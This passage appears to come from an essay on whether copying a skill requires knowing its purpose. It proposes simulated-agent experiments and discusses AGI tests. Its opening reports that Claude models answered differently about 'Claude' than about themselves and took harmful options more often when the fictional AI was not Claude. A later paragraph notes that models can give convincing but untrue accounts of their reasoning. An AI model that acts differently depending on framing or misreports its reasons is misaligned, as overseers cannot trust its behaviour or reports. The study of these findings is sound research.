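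A model may infer people's aims correctly without adopting them. After training on documents about the constitution, Claude models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to take the harmful option in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Tests of whether a model can state its developers' values measure only what it knows about those values.

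## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

A language model's answers about values show what it knows, but not whether it learned this from behaviour or from a written explanation. Many experiments on children and animals are just as hard to interpret, because at least two of the three views could explain the results. A better experiment would begin with a case where the views predict different behaviour.

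The experiments in the table are for a learner that has seen many demonstrations and can already copy the ordinary performance. The last column lists the views that each result could separate.

| What changes | Explanation view | Copying view | Prediction view | What the result separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual means is blocked | Finds another means | Repeats the usual step or stops | Finds another means, after varied training | Copying view from the other two |
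| The demonstration fails | Completes the act | Repeats the failed movements | Completes the act if it has seen similar aims succeed | Copying view from the other two |
| A step is accidental | Leaves it out | Leaves it out if other performances lack it | Leaves it out | Nothing |
| A step is useless | Leaves it out, or keeps it because of a wrong guess | Keeps it if it always occurs | Keeps it if it always occurs | Nothing |
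| The surroundings change | Adjusts | Adjusts only within the range it has seen | Adjusts beyond that range, after varied training | Nothing if the change is small; copying view from the other two if it is large |
| The aim is new to the learner | Guesses the aim, or can't copy the behaviour | Copies the behaviour without the aim | Mistakes it for a familiar aim, then learns it from more examples | All three |

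Useless steps tell us little because a supporter of any view can explain why a learner keeps them. An accidental step is informative only if the learner sees just one demonstration, and Byrne accepts that parsing doesn't work in that case.

The most useful test would involve behaviour with an unfamiliar aim. If Deutsch is right that Bayesian updating can't produce new guesses, a learner that can only choose among familiar aims should fail to copy such behaviour when it is complex. A learner that uses Byrne's parsing should copy it as well as usual, because parsing makes no use of the aim.

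A learner that adapts when the means is blocked must know something about the aim, but it may not have needed that knowledge to copy the skill. A learner that copies an intricate skill and then fails every test of what the steps are for would be more damaging to Deutsch's account, because Deutsch says this is impossible.

Counting the demonstrations each learner needs would test a milder claim, that someone who understands the explanation of a behaviour needs only a few examples where others need many. A host of Sana's podcast *Strange Loop* suggested this when Deutsch appeared on it in September 2025, and Deutsch agreed. That claim leaves open whether a learner without the explanation could copy the behaviour after seeing enough examples. Deutsch also made the stronger claim that apes can't copy anything with a complex purpose.

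### Controls

Each of these tests needs an untaught baseline. For a neural network, researchers can use an untrained copy and a second copy trained on the same actions shuffled among different scenes.

The conditions also need to be equally eye-catching, which they may not have been in the head-touch experiment, where the adult wrapped herself in a blanket. An obstacle should therefore appear equally often in every condition, sometimes in the learner's way and sometimes to one side.

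The skill should contain new elements as well as a new order, because otherwise Deutsch can say that the learner already had a built-in meaning for each element. With people or apes, an experimenter might use a tool whose tip moves the opposite way from its handle, after checking that none of the learners can already control it. Each group also needs enough learners for the experiment to detect a realistic difference, and most of the head-touch experiments had too few.

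Researchers testing an AI model have to know everything in its training data, so they can be sure that none of it explains the purpose of the behaviour, and they have to avoid any later training with rewards.

### A design with simulated agents

Suppose a simulated village contains eight kinds of goods, including embers, rope and flour. Each agent wants one kind in its hut and can make it at a bench, fetch it from a store or swap something for it with a neighbour. The eight goals and three means give 24 pairings. Each pairing takes at least ten actions to carry out, and the layout of the village changes every time. The programmers know what every agent wants because they set the goals, but the records contain only what each agent sees and does.

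In the training data, no agent ever wants flour or one other of the eight goods, which removes six pairings. For each of the other six goods, the programmers leave out one means, which removes six more. The network learns from the remaining 12. The data might show agents making embers and fetching them from the store but never swapping for them, although it shows agents swapping for four other goods. It also includes some agents that switch to another means when they find one blocked.

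The network starts from random settings and learns only by behavioural cloning, predicting each action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. It has no familiar actions to rely on, because even walking to the bench takes several commands that it must learn to combine.

In the main test, an agent starts gathering materials for embers. Then the bench breaks and the store closes, while a neighbour offers all eight goods. If the network has learned that the agent wants embers and that swapping is a way to get things, it should predict a swap for embers. A network that guesses at random will be right one time in eight. A network that has learned only what agents usually swap for will predict one of the four familiar goods, which don't include embers.

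But a network could pass by linking ember materials to embers, without representing that anyone wants them. The programmers can check for this by having a neighbour deliver embers to the hut halfway through. An agent that wanted embers now has no reason to continue, while the link between materials and embers is unchanged. They can also leave half-finished work on the bench. A learner that understands what the early steps contribute should skip them, while one that has learned only their order should repeat them.

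Next, researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the agent's goal from the network's internal state in some scenes, then test it on others. The formula has to do much better than one fitted to an untrained network, because that network's state also carries some information about what the agent has been doing.

They can then try to change the goal. Let e be the internal state while the agent is after embers, and let m(embers) and m(rope) be the average states for agents with each goal, taken over the same layouts. The researchers replace e with

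e + k × [m(rope) − m(embers)]

where k sets the strength of the change. If the network uses this information as a goal, its actions should change to suit rope in every layout. It should head for the store when the store has rope, and for a neighbour when the store is closed. If the same edit always produces a left turn, the researchers have probably found a habit. Edits of the same size in random directions show how often any disturbance would have done as well.

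Kobayashi and colleagues have already done much of this, but every subgoal had appeared in their demonstrations, and the controllers that steered their networks had to be trained separately. Arghal and colleagues and Okcu and colleagues also came close, but the language model they tested had probably been trained on a lot of text about doors and keys.

### Results that would count against each view

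A network would count against the explanation view if it copied the 12 demonstrated pairings reliably in new layouts but did no better than chance when the usual means were blocked. The evidence would be stronger if the network also repeated steps that someone had already done for it. Researchers could then delete all the information about the goal that their formula can extract and test whether the network still copied the skill. One convincing case would refute Deutsch's claim that such copying is impossible.

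The copying view would be weakened if knowledge of goals always came before reliable copying. Researchers can test this by saving snapshots of each network throughout training and examining them. If no network copied reliably before its goal became readable, and every network lost the whole skill when researchers deleted the goal, then regularities alone would not have been enough for these learners, though they might still be enough for others.

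If networks predicted the agents' actions accurately but contained no goal that affected their own actions, that would be evidence against the prediction view. One such result would prove little, because simple shortcuts may be good enough in a small village. Researchers should therefore train some networks on two goals and others on four or six, with the same total number of demonstrations. The prediction view implies that networks rely more on goals as the behaviour becomes more varied. If variety made no difference, the view would be wrong at least about learners of this kind.

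The flour case tests whether the network can recognise an aim that wasn't in its training data. If it is shown an agent starting to make flour and correctly predicts a swap for flour, it has gone beyond the six goals it was trained on. Deutsch could object that it has only filled a blank in a familiar pattern, "the agent wants X". But he doesn't reject combining old ideas altogether. Speaking to Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files III*, he objected only to the claim that creativity is "just" mixing things together. He also said that explanations let people leap across gaps that evolution can't cross, because evolution needs every small change to work.

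A harder test would therefore use a different kind of aim, such as keeping rope away from a neighbour. The researchers would add demonstrations of it a few at a time. If the explanation view is right, the network could not copy this behaviour in new layouts until it had inferred the agent's aim.

### Deutsch's objection to fixed tests

Deutsch might say that no such experiment can reveal understanding. In the 2019 essay, he writes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think as people do, would have "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. He adds that testing a program while trying to create an AGI could be counterproductive or even immoral. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. On the Sana podcast, he said the first sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is,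 not anything a machine did.

Later that month Deutsch accepted a test based on what a machine does. On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future model would be an AGI if it figured out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and could explain its thinking. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. He also conceded that he had been wrong about conversation. But he has not changed his mind about current systems. In The Spectator Australia's *David Deutsch* (2025), published that December, he says that large language models are not the way to AGI.

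Altman's test is less fixed than it sounds. The fuller wording in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* requires the model to tell the story of how it did the work and why it chose that problem. This matters to Deutsch, who says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Someone would have to judge whether the model's story was any good, and also whether it was true, because a model can write a convincing account of its reasons that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Checking whether the story was true would take the same kind of internal evidence as the village experiment.

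Deutsch's claim about imitation is much narrower than the question of how to test for AGI, and researchers can look for a counterexample to it without a theory of thinking. But both sides would first have to agree on how complex the behaviour must be and what would count as knowing a purpose. Otherwise a supporter of Deutsch could dismiss any copied skill as too simple, or insist that the learner must have guessed the purpose without anyone detecting it.

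### Quantum gravity and the 1911 test

A physicist has already used AI to work on quantum gravity. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty four-dimensional spacetime. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that OpenAI's model helped with several of the calculations and proofs over months. Chandrasekaran works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team.

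The theory has serious gaps. An important step is to show that a region of limited size has at least one possible quantum state, and only finitely many independent ones. Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, argues that the preprint establishes neither, and shows that in a simplified version of the theory, the limit on size excludes every state once the calculation includes fine enough detail. Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, objects that the preprint takes a central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom instead of showing that the theory has it. He adds that physics has no equivalent of Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

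The model also had a human collaborator, so this isn't the case that Altman described. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that, in general, people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's AI results. Frank's *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) says that for OpenAI's earlier mathematical results, people gave the systems both the problems and the history of work on them. Deutsch cares most about choosing the problem.

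Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with stricter control over what the model has read. As The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Like the village experiment, this keeps the answer out of the training data. It would be difficult to do properly, since a single later textbook in the data could spoil the test.

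Both proposals test discovery, because the system would have nothing to copy. Nobody has produced a finished theory of quantum gravity, and nobody had produced general relativity by 1911. A system that failed might still understand the purpose of everything it had seen people do, as most physics students do without discovering a new theory. Success would show that the system can create knowledge, but not whether a less capable learner could copy a skill without understanding it.

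Deutsch might not accept this distinction, because he thinks learning an old idea takes the same creative process as discovering a new one. If he is right, a system that passed either test could also copy with understanding. But using a test of discovery to decide what imitation requires would assume what Byrne disputes.

Researchers could turn Hassabis's proposal into a test of imitation by giving the 1911 model a few of Einstein's worked calculations from 1915, such as the one for Mercury's orbit. They would then ask it how much the Sun bends starlight, a problem that requires changing some of the steps. A model that had copied only the form of the calculation would probably change the wrong ones. However, unlike the agents in the village, who never explain anything, physicists usually explain their steps, so the model might learn the purpose of each step from Einstein's words.
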